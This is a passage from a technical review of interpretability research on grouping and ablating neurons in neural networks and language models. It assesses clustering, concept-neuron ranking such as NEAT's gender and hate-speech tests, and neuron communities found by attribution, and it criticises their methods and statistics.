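In a transformer, the division could arise because two neurons can have nearly identical input weights and completely different output vectors. Training might lead neurons with similar input weights to have similar output vectors too, but the architecture doesn't require it.

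Clustering neurons by activation can group neurons that have different effects on the model's output, which matters when the clusters are then ablated. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both fire on medical text, but neuron 1 promotes the word "hospital" and neuron 2 promotes "dosage". Neuron 3 also promotes "hospital", but fires on text about insurance. Clustering by activation puts neurons 1 and 2 together, and ablating them would make both words less likely in medical text. A researcher who wanted to stop the model from predicting "hospital" would have suppressed "dosage" as well and left neuron 3 intact. The same cluster might be the right one for studying how the model handles medical text.

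Clustering by effect is only a partial solution. Lange and colleagues ignored the sign of each similarity, so a neuron that raises a score and one that lowers it can count as similar. Removing both could have less effect than removing either. Their downstream measures also describe the effects of very small changes to the activations, while ablation can be a large change. They tested only simple networks on one easy task, so the mismatch might be larger or smaller in a language model.

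Their results give one reason to expect activation clusters to be useful. Dropout strongly increased clustering, apparently by making neurons behave like near-copies of each other. If near-copies also have similar output vectors, they can back each other up. A cluster would contain all of them, so removing it could reveal an effect that removing any one neuron does not.

### What happens when researchers disable clusters

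*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by many of the same researchers as the work on clusterability, tested whether clusters of neurons matter more than random groups. It applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, linking neurons by either their weights or the correlations between their activations. It then split each cluster by layer and compared the damage from disabling each part with the damage from disabling 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

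For each cluster, the researchers calculated its rank among the 20 groups as a fraction p, which is close to 0 if disabling the cluster did the most damage. They combined the n clusters of a network into a single number,

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ,

which would average 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups. F was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, ranging from 1.10 to 2.54, so there were more highly important clusters than chance would produce. Weights worked about as well as activations for finding them.

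However, the typical cluster was often less important than a random group. A second measure compared the damage from disabling each cluster with the average damage from disabling its random groups, and by this measure the random groups mattered more in 13 of the 20 combinations. In VGG-16, an ImageNet network, the best set of clusters did roughly one and a half times as much damage as random groups. In a similar network trained on a ten-class task, one set did only about half as much damage as random groups, even though its F was 1.50. Both results can hold because F gives extra weight to clusters with very low p, and a network can have a few crucial clusters and many that hardly matter.

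The clusters were also rarely specific to a class. In every combination, ablating a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than ablating a random group. Yet for most networks, an image generated to activate a whole cluster did so more strongly than one generated to activate a random group. The neurons in a cluster therefore seemed to share inputs without sharing a class, which resembles the mismatch that Lange and colleagues found. A cluster could still represent a more general concept such as fur, since ablating it would affect many animal classes at once. The researchers recommend clustering to screen for groups that deserve closer study, which seems right given how much the clusters differed in importance.

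Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, used the MoEfication method to divide T5's neurons into clusters, called experts, without changing how the model works. They measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems involving word meanings, facts or language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each problem, they checked whether the most predictive 1% of neurons in each layer were concentrated in certain experts.

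Experts were more likely than random groups to contain significantly more predictive neurons than chance would produce, but the gap varied. For the language tasks, 12.0% of experts met this standard, compared with 0.7% of random groups. The figures were 21.4% and 6.1% for facts, and 33.8% and 25.2% for word meanings. Random groups passed the statistical test so often because many of the same neurons were predictive for several problems, which violates the test's assumption that the problems are independent. Without the comparison to random groups, the result for word meanings would have looked much stronger than it is.

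To test whether the model depends on the experts, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of the most predictive ones in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of those in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. When more than 6% of neurons were disturbed, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. They concluded that neurons in an expert work together, so even highly predictive neurons cannot perform a function well without the rest.

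Other explanations are possible. The ranking measured how well a neuron's activity predicted the answers, which need not match its influence on them. The researchers also compared predictive experts with scattered neurons but not with randomly chosen experts, so disturbing any set of neurons that normally fire together might have done similar damage. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that the researchers had not used to choose the experts, which suggests that the model needed these experts for much more than the original tasks. Adding noise also differs from removing neurons, because noise can make a neuron write to the residual stream when it would normally be silent.

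The same researchers ran a test closer to ablation on Switch Transformer, a model with built-in experts. They blocked the experts associated with a task and then briefly trained the model on that task. Its average score was 72.78%, compared with 74.45% when it could use only those experts and 73.23% with no restriction. The model evidently did almost as well without its supposedly specialised experts, although the extra training may have helped other experts replace them.

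### How well clusters match task neurons at different depths

Clusters might correspond to concepts better in some layers than in others. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied Mistral 7B, a language model, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. They first selected neurons that were more active on one kind of input, such as text about biology, than on a broad reference dataset. To lower Mistral's accuracy on that kind of text by about 20%, they had to remove the top-ranked 3.4% of its MLP neurons on average.

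Many of these groups were quite selective. Removing the biology neurons lowered next-token accuracy on biology text to 78% of its original value, but only to 96% on chemistry and 99% on code from GitHub. In one exception, removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, lower than it was after removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves.

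The researchers then divided each MLP layer into equal-sized clusters, 128 per layer in Mistral and 96 in ViT, by applying k-means to the input weights, as in MoEfication. To see whether the selected neurons fell into the same clusters, they counted how many each cluster contained, sorted the clusters from most to fewest, and plotted the running total. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and approaches 1 if they are concentrated in very few clusters.

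Even randomly scattered neurons would score above 0.5. With 3.4% of neurons selected, a cluster in Mistral would contain about four selected neurons on average, but some would contain seven or eight by chance. Models with random weights are therefore a better baseline than 0.5. In the same analysis, the selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained models than in the random ones. The match with clusters was strongest in the early layers of ViT, while in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle.

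Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that clusters match categories of input more closely in layers near the text or image, and that similar activity is a poorer guide to those categories in the middle layers. This is plausible, since the middle layers of a language model combine information from many words. But they clustered neurons by input weights and did not measure joint activity, so input weights may instead be a poorer guide to activity in the middle layers. They also removed only the selected neurons, never whole clusters, so their results show where a cluster might be a reasonable substitute for a group chosen by task, but not what removing the cluster would do.

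### Neurons that belong to several groups

All the methods described so far put each neuron in exactly one cluster, but a polysemantic neuron would need to be in several. In the earlier made-up example, four neurons represented six phrases, each with its own pair. Any division of the four neurons into two pairs keeps the neurons together for only two phrases and splits them for the other four, however good the similarity measure is. Larger clusters would keep more pairs together, but removing a cluster would then damage more phrases.

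Another method clusters the contexts in which a neuron fires, rather than the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether one neuron's different contexts can be distinguished by which other neurons are active. They selected 50 random neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, and used k-means to sort each neuron's contexts into 16 clusters according to the activity of the layer's other neurons, excluding the eight most frequently active.

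Another language model, Claude Sonnet, then judged the results. Given examples from two of a neuron's clusters and a new context from one of them, it chose the right cluster 93.3% of the time. In a harder version, instead of examples, Claude was shown what the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster respond to. It matched contexts to the right set of four 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a few associated neurons often carry enough information to tell which of a neuron's meanings applies, though Claude had to choose between only two clusters at a time.

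One of their examples shows how this can work. They asked Gemma to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22:

| Neuron | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", but also words such as "transparent", "display" and "visibility" |
| 7405 | words for various colours, and the word "colour" itself |
| 10102 | "red" and similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy" |

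"Red" is the only word that all of these neurons respond to, though each also responds to others. The researchers also examined a transcoder, a wider layer that they had trained to imitate the MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. One of its features responded only to "red". This feature's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with that of neuron 5039 (1 would mean the same direction) and 0.78 with that of a weighted combination of four neurons, including all three in the table.

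Transcoders don't reliably find such combinations. In the later layers of the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, about half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which makes it less certain that the original model uses them. The "red" feature may therefore be a convenient way to describe the three neurons rather than something the model uses.

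Other concepts seem to need combinations of neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron that best indicated the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder features it did 75.6% of the time. A language model has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons, so dividing the layer into separate clusters could not give each phrase its own group.

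Letting groups overlap would solve the problem of deciding where each neuron belongs, since neuron 5039 could be in one group for "red" and another for "transparent". Ablation would still be imprecise. Removing all three neurons in the table should weaken "red" most, because "red" would lose three contributions, but it would probably also weaken "transparent", "teddy" and colours other than red.

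## Ranked neurons against clusters in one model

Studies of ranked neurons and of clusters usually involve different models and tasks, which makes the two methods hard to compare. Kavuri and colleagues, who released NEAT in August 2025, tried both on GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 36 layers of 5,120 MLP neurons each, or 184,320 in all. Removing a few top-ranked neurons made the model favour one gender in its predictions, while removing clusters made it worse at recognising both. But the two tests differed in so many other ways that they don't show which method finds better groups.

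### Scoring each neuron

The method starts with a concept vector, which represents a concept such as hate speech. Kavuri and colleagues ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through the model and averaged the residual stream after the last layer, first over the tokens in each comment and then over the comments. They fed this vector, c, back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token (the vector the model starts with when it processes that token).

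They then zeroed one neuron at a time and converted its layer's output directly into next-token probabilities, skipping any later layers. The neuron's effect score is

E = Σ |log p′(t) − log p(t)|,

where the sum runs over a list of words t that represent the concept, and p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after the removal. The neurons with the highest scores are the "concept neurons". Testing every neuron on every comment would take about 369 million runs, while this method takes about 184,000, plus 2,000 to build the vector.

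The score skips the later layers, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has through them. This matters most for early layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) found most gender-related neurons in the early layers of two newer models.

The score can also be high for neurons unrelated to the concept. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 0.1. The total probability of all other words then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so each becomes 1.8 times as likely if their proportions stay the same. With a list of 20 hateful words, the neuron scores 20 × log 1.8, or about 11.8. A neuron whose removal halves the probability of one rare slur scores only about 0.7. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of each change, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as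 highly as one that promotes them.

For gender, the researchers built one vector from 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and another from 2,000 in stereotypically female ones. They scored "male" neurons by the total change for masculine words, such as "he" and "king", minus the total change for feminine words, such as "she" and "queen", and scored "female" neurons by the reverse. If the two lists are equally long, a change that affects all words equally cancels out, so the gender score avoids the problem with "the" that affects the hate score.

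Concept vectors may contain little information specific to the concept. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. In one late layer, the five words that best matched the average were the same for all three genres, and included "massive" and "unthinkable". When they subtracted the average for general text, the best matches became words like "mystical", "interstellar" and "triumph".

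Kavuri and colleagues subtracted nothing from their vectors, which could therefore mostly represent what all text has in common. It is unclear how serious this problem is for GPT-2 large. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, found that token representations in GPT-2 large resemble each other much less than those in the two smaller GPT-2 models do. But Jorgensen and colleagues found a shared component in GPT-2 large that grew in the last few layers, where the concept vectors come from. If the male and female vectors are nearly the same, the difference between male and female neurons comes mostly from the word lists. A vector built from ordinary Wikipedia comments would have been a simple check on the hate vector.

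### Why the clusters are bands of activation strength

To form clusters, Kavuri and colleagues fed in the concept vector, recorded each neuron's activation, and grouped the activations into k clusters with k-means. They then removed the cluster with the highest average effect score. Their formula for the activations multiplies the same vector c by every neuron's input weights, but the text describes a full run of the model, in which each layer would receive a different vector.

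Because the clustering uses only one number per neuron, each cluster is a range of activations, and the boundary between two neighbouring clusters is halfway between their centres. If four neurons have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 2.1, grouping them into two clusters will separate the weak pair from the strong pair. One neuron in the strong pair could promote "she" and the other "Tuesday". The clustering doesn't use the neurons' output vectors, their layers or their activity on other inputs, so it can't identify neurons that share a concept.

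Zeroing a neuron removes its activation times its output vector, so neurons with strong activations tend to have larger effects. The cluster with the highest average effect is therefore probably one of the most active, and highly active neurons can be important for almost everything the model does. When Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, disabled the 50 MLP neurons with the largest activations in Llama-7B, the model's arithmetic accuracy fell from 51.9% to 7.2%.

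Zeroing just two neurons did similar damage, lowering arithmetic accuracy to 7.5% and reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%. Yu and Ananiadou had noticed these neurons while studying gendered predictions, but the neurons were active mainly on the special token that starts every text. In NEAT, the concept vector is the model's only input, so it occupies the first position. If GPT-2 large has similar neurons that respond to the first position, the concept vector would probably activate them whatever concept it represents.

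### The gender results

Kavuri and colleagues tested the model on short biographies. After each one, they added up the probabilities of masculine and feminine next tokens separately, and took the gender with the larger total as the model's prediction. The gender gap is the absolute difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women.

| What they removed | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Average | Gender gap |
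|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 3.3 |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% | 55.8% | 83.7 |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% | 49.7% | 93.6 |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% | 83.9% | 29.4 |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% | 52.1% | 94.2 |
| "Cluster of 5" | 70.2% | 46.8% | 58.5% | 23.4 |
| "Cluster of 20" | 51.8% | 29.4% | 40.6% | 22.4 |
| "Cluster of 33" | 42.7% | 40.5% | 41.6% | 2.2 |
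| "Cluster of 50" | 35.8% | 19.3% | 27.6% | 16.6 |
| "Cluster of 100" | 16.8% | 9.7% | 13.3% | 7.1 |

Removing the first female neuron, one of 184,320, made the model label 86% of women as men but barely changed its accuracy on men. Removing male neurons had the opposite effect, though removing just one did less damage.

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent male-specific or female-specific information. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that each neuron makes either masculine or feminine words more likely regardless of the biography. Suppose the log of the ratio of masculine to feminine probability is 3 for a man's biography and −3 for a woman's. If removing a neuron lowers both numbers by 5, they become −2 and −8. The model now labels both people as women, so its accuracy on men falls from 100% to 0% and its accuracy on women stays at 100%. But the two numbers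 are still six apart, so the model distinguishes the biographies as well as before. Such a shift would explain why removing the male neurons raised accuracy on women. Comparing the log ratios for men and women after the removal would show whether the model had lost any information about gender.

Removing the clusters lowered accuracy on both genders. This mostly explains their small gender gaps, since a model that got every biography wrong would have a gap of zero. Removing the "cluster of 33" leaves a smaller gap than in the intact model, but the model then gets most men's and most women's biographies wrong. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy and suggest that by this point the removal had reached neurons for both genders. The gap rises again to 16.6 points for the "cluster of 50", so the low value at 33 may be a coincidence.

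Some of the cluster results are also hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, which labels every biography as male or female. A model with no information about gender would label the same share of men and women as male, so its average accuracy would be 50% whatever the share. If it labelled 70% of each group as male, for example, it would be right about 70% of the men and 30% of the women. The ranked neurons fit this, with averages that never fall below 49.7%. But an average of 13.3% would mean that the model labelled 83% of men as women and 90% of women as men, so its labels would have to track gender closely but in reverse. It seems more likely that the clusters were scored differently, perhaps by counting a biography as wrong if the model didn't produce a gendered word. In that case, the low accuracy could mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text.

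The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes a test on 400 biographies, so one biography should change an accuracy by at least 0.25 points. But accuracy on women was 99.17%, 99.19% and 99.21% after the removal of 7, 9 and 11 male neurons, and differences that small would require thousands of biographies.

### What "cluster of 33" means

According to the description of the method, the number should be k, the number of clusters, but the discussion of the results refers to the point at which "33 neurons are deactivated". The paper doesn't give the size of any cluster, so readers can't use the sizes to work out whether the number counts clusters or neurons.

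If the number is k, the average cluster would contain:

| Number of clusters | Average neurons per cluster | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,160 | 50% |
| 5 | 36,864 | 20% |
| 20 | 9,216 | 5% |
| 33 | about 5,585 | 3% |
| 100 | about 1,843 | 1% |

The clusters would get smaller as k rose, yet removing them did more damage. Average accuracy was 70.1% for the top "cluster of 2" and 13.3% for the "cluster of 100". K-means doesn't produce equal clusters, and if most activations are close to zero, a cluster of strongly active neurons could be tiny even when k is 2. That would explain why the model still worked without the top "cluster of 2", but not why removing narrower bands usually did more harm.

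The damage grows with the number, which makes more sense if the number counts neurons. But k-means doesn't let researchers choose a cluster's size, so clusters of exactly 50, 75 and 100 neurons would be odd. Another row, "Cluster of 2 (Other 20 Clusters)", with an average accuracy of 28.4%, doesn't clearly fit either interpretation.

The comparison between ranking and clustering is very difficult to interpret because the "cluster of 100" could contain 100 neurons or thousands, compared with at most 11 ranked neurons. The researchers also ran no control that removed random groups of the same size. Even with matched sizes, the selection scores would have differed. Individual neurons were ranked by the difference between their effects on masculine and feminine words, but clusters were ranked by the ordinary effect score, which doesn't distinguish the direction of the concept. There is no particular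 reason to expect a cluster chosen that way to affect one gender's words more than the other's. A fairer test would cluster neurons by their output vectors, choose a cluster by the same gender score, and compare it with the same number of top-ranked neurons.

### Stereotypes in Indian contexts

Kavuri and colleagues also tested the model on IndiBias after removing the ranked neurons. IndiBias pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, based on stereotypes in India. The test measures how often the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. The intact model did so for 61.3% of 561 pairs. Removing 11 male neurons lowered this to 50.3%, removing 11 female neurons lowered it to 50.1%, and removing one male and one female neuron lowered it to 50.6%.

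They treat 50% as the ideal, but a model could also score 50% by choosing at random. If the pairs differ in gendered words, a model that always preferred the feminine version could score 50% too, as long as that version was the stereotypical one in half of the pairs. The second possibility is a real concern because removing the same 11 male neurons made the model label almost everyone in the biographies as a woman. The results would be more convincing with a check that the model still preferred sensible sentences to nonsense.

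### The hate speech test

For hate speech, Kavuri and colleagues removed the ten top-ranked neurons and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences from the 2,000 they had used to build the concept vector. The average probability fell to 0.0000053, and the correct token ranked between about 10,600th and 19,000th.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform distribution would give each one a probability of about 0.00002. The damaged model gave the correct token only about a quarter of that. This looks more like a general collapse than a loss of only the model's knowledge of hate speech, because a model with that narrower loss should still assign higher probabilities to common and grammatical words, and so should usually do better than a uniform distribution.

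Similar collapses happen on text unrelated to hate speech. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of neurons whose removal would ruin their predictions. They asked one 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. "Paris" still had a probability of 0.46 after they zeroed two neurons, but when they zeroed a third, its probability fell to 0.000005 and it ranked 30,698th. These may not be MLP neurons in the usual sense, because they use a much broader definition of a neuron, which gives over a billion in a model of about this size.

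Kavuri and colleagues did not report testing the damaged model on ordinary text. If it had also failed on recipes or football reports, the neurons would be important for language in general. The paper also omits the sentences because of what they say, so readers can't check whether the last tokens were hateful words. One of the comparison methods left the average probability at 0.987, so the tokens must have been very easy to predict, and they might have been punctuation or part of a repeated phrase.

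NEAT's advantage over other methods is also smaller than the average probabilities suggest. The strongest alternative scores neurons by how much removing them lowers the log probability of the model's top prediction for one sentence. It left an average probability of 0.100, almost 19,000 times as high as NEAT did, but its average log probability was −10.9, compared with −12.2 for NEAT. Both averages would result if the alternative had failed to disrupt just one of the ten sentences. A single probability near 1 would raise the average to about 0.1, and the log probabilities for the other nine sentences would average about −12.1, almost the same as NEAT's.

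The test shows that a search using a single vector can find ten very influential neurons out of 184,320, and that their effect carries over from one sentence to another. It can't show that these neurons represent hate speech, and it doesn't show that removing them would make the model's writing less hateful, except by making it incoherent.

### Later tests of gender neurons

No one seems to have published a replication of NEAT or its clustering test, but two papers from May 2026 address some of the gaps. You et al. identified sets of feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They asked each model to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms, with the neurons for the other two disabled. They counted words of all three kinds in the output, and human judges checked whether the sentences had kept their meaning. They report that this controlled gender more precisely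 than two earlier methods and that quality remained stable. This suggests that disabling a set of gender neurons need not ruin a model, although the instruction to use a particular gender probably helped.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether ablating neurons can remove stereotypes without damaging factual knowledge of gender, such as the fact that a sister is female. In Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

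| Prompts | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Stereotypical | Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Stereotypical | Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual | Expected gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |

The ablation made both the stereotypical answer and the opposite one less likely, so it mostly made the model less likely to name a gender at all. It also weakened correct answers about people whose gender the prompt had made clear. Removing random neurons had no significant effect. Veloso and Schütze then removed only neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical prompts but not for factual ones, and the effect was too weak to change the model's final answers.

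## Groups of neurons that influence the same predictions

Neurons can respond to something together without the rest of the network using them as a group. Cammarata describes a well-known case from 2019 in which an image network's car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and a colleague took this to mean that the network stored cars in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to use, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. Grouping neurons by their influence on the output is one way to avoid this mistake.

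Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, without choosing any concepts in advance. They then looked at what those predictions had in common.

### From single prompts to communities

The search used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and web pages about mathematics, plus about 500,000 aimed at particular behaviours, such as grammar, code and quiz questions. For each prompt, the researchers took the token ŷ that the model ranked highest and gave every MLP neuron the attribution score

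score(i) = | aᵢ · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂aᵢ |,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. Like the score that Onami and colleagues used, it estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron, in this case on the log probability. For an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. As with NEAT's effect score, a neuron that works against the prediction can score as highly as one that supports it.

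The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons.

They then built a graph that links neurons appearing on the same lists. Raw counts of shared lists would mostly link neurons that appear on many lists, so they used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. Suppose two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million lists. They would share about 10 lists by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so sharing 40 gives a z-score above 9. Two neurons that each appear on a million lists would share about 100,000 by chance, and sharing 100,500 gives a z-score below 2. The researchers kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared lists.

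To divide the graph into communities, they used the Leiden algorithm, which searches for the division that maximises

Q = Σ (zᵢⱼ − γ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons in the same community, and zᵢⱼ is 0 for pairs without a link. The constant γ, called the resolution, sets how strong the links must be to justify putting neurons together. Suppose the links between three neurons have z-scores of 300, 300 and 100. With γ at 128, grouping all three gives a Q of 316, while grouping only a strongly linked pair gives 172. With γ at 256, grouping all three gives −68 and the pair gives 44, so the algorithm leaves the third neuron out.

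No single resolution suited every behaviour, so the researchers used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the communities. At any one resolution, a neuron belongs to only one community, but communities from different resolutions can overlap, which partly allows for polysemantic neurons. The researchers discarded communities with more than 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which appeared on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.

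### Three tests

The scores estimate only what each neuron does by itself, so the researchers tested the communities by zeroing neurons on about ten million new prompts. In each test, they zeroed neurons in some or all of the layers that contain a community's neurons and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

| Test | Neurons they zeroed in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
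|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model is certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

The layer necessity test is included because a group of neurons can be trivially sufficient. If a prediction barely depends on the MLP neurons in the chosen layers, zeroing nearly all of them hardly changes it, so any group would appear sufficient.

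Even with this safeguard, "sufficient" has a narrow meaning, because the attention layers, the MLP neurons in all other layers and the neurons at earlier tokens still work as usual. A community that passes all three tests accounts only for what certain MLP layers contribute to a prediction at the last token, and that contribution may be a small part of the computation.

### The "an" community

The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" has one neuron in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they sampled without checking whether the community passed the tests on them.

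| Neurons they zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The community | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the community and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

On most of these prompts, keeping ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing six random neurons caused almost no divergence, but this is weaker evidence for the community because most neurons have little influence on any given prediction.

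One example suggests that the community helps the model choose words whose first sound fits after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gave "essential" a probability of 0.75. Without the community, its top prediction was "crucial", which means nearly the same thing but can't follow "an". Some other predictions stayed the same, such as "example" after "to give you an", probably because the phrase is common enough to determine the next word.

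Zeroing the six neurons did more damage than zeroing almost everything in their layers. This may be because other neurons in these layers promote words beginning with consonants, and the six neurons normally outweigh them. Zeroing whole layers would remove both groups. If so, the effect of removing a group depends partly on which opposing neurons remain.

The community also seems quite specific. The full version passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in the article "an". But this count leaves out prompts where the divergence was below 0.7, so the community may have smaller effects elsewhere.

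### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if some community passes all three tests on it for at least one layer. By this standard, the communities explained 10.3% of the new prompts. A single community explained at least four layers for 8.7% of the prompts and at least twelve layers for 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer for about 6.7%. The percentages were almost the same on the prompts the researchers had used to build the communities, so the communities were not just fitted to those prompts.

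With thousands of communities and several choices of layers for each, some prompts will pass by luck. To measure this, the researchers ran a smaller comparison with communities built from one million prompts. They shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers and the number of communities each neuron appeared in. The best 10,000 real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for the shuffled groups.

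The real groupings therefore matter, but the 2.91% is too large to ignore. Some neurons are probably so influential that almost any group containing one would pass the tests, so a community might pass because of one such neuron, even if its other members contribute little.

The same comparison also scored neurons in other ways. Communities built from activation size alone explained 2.72% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. Those built from the gradient alone explained 6.31%. These results fit Lange and colleagues' finding that, in image classifiers, neurons with similar activity often had different effects on the output.

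### What the communities do

To see which behaviours the communities support, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, examples of predictions made with and without each community. The model classified 5,281 communities found at a resolution of 256.

| Behaviour | Example | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Predicting "each" in "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
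| Token suppression | Holding back the word "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a word from its first part | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Promoting vocabulary about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copying a file name, multiplying | 3.7% | 2.9% |
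| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Few communities of neurons deal with grammar, but they affect many prompts, because a rule such as when to use "an" applies to text on any subject. Many of the other communities have a much narrower function than representing a concept. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 suppresses the word "fraction" and related forms. Removing the pair raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74.

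Topics and facts are rare. Communities at this resolution explain 5.74% of all prompts, so topics account for less than 0.2% of all prompts. The same is true of the retrieval and computation class, which includes copying and arithmetic as well as recalled facts. These figures are rough because the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge, but the method clearly found few groups for the kinds of concept that NEAT targeted.

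One reason is that ordinary text seldom requires a model to recall a particular fact at a particular token, and only about 50,000 of the more than ten million prompts used in the search were quiz questions. Facts may also depend on too many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. They describe facts as reaching the answer through several paths. If so, removing a small group of neurons on one path may not be enough to change the answer.

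The method also covers only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found. Those cells are active at the end of a name, which often comes several words before the answer.

### The other 90% of prompts

The model could still have small groups for most predictions, despite the uncovered prompts. The search could have missed a group because the model used it on too few prompts, the attribution scores were wrong, or the algorithm split the group up.

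There is little reason to assume that a better search would find small groups for everything. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts of one model, and its prediction error still rose by 2.9%. To stay within the same limit, inneratom-ai had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of the neurons in Gemma 3 models. Both chose neurons by activation strength, so a better selection might need fewer. But they tried to preserve the whole prediction across all layers, and they kept so many more than 128 neurons that small communities probably account for only part of the MLP computation on most prompts.

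Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model develops a separate small group of neurons for a behaviour that is frequent and requires a precise answer, such as closing a parenthesis. This is plausible, but frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find, so the coverage figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Groups in a two-step question

Other researchers start with a particular task and trace its circuit, which consists of the neurons that produce the answer and the connections between them. Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

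For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still answered with state capitals, but those of other states. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state and names its capital in two separate steps.

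The researchers chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. When the multiplier was negative, as in the test of the Obama neuron, the result shows that the group can change the answer, but not necessarily that the answer depends on the group.

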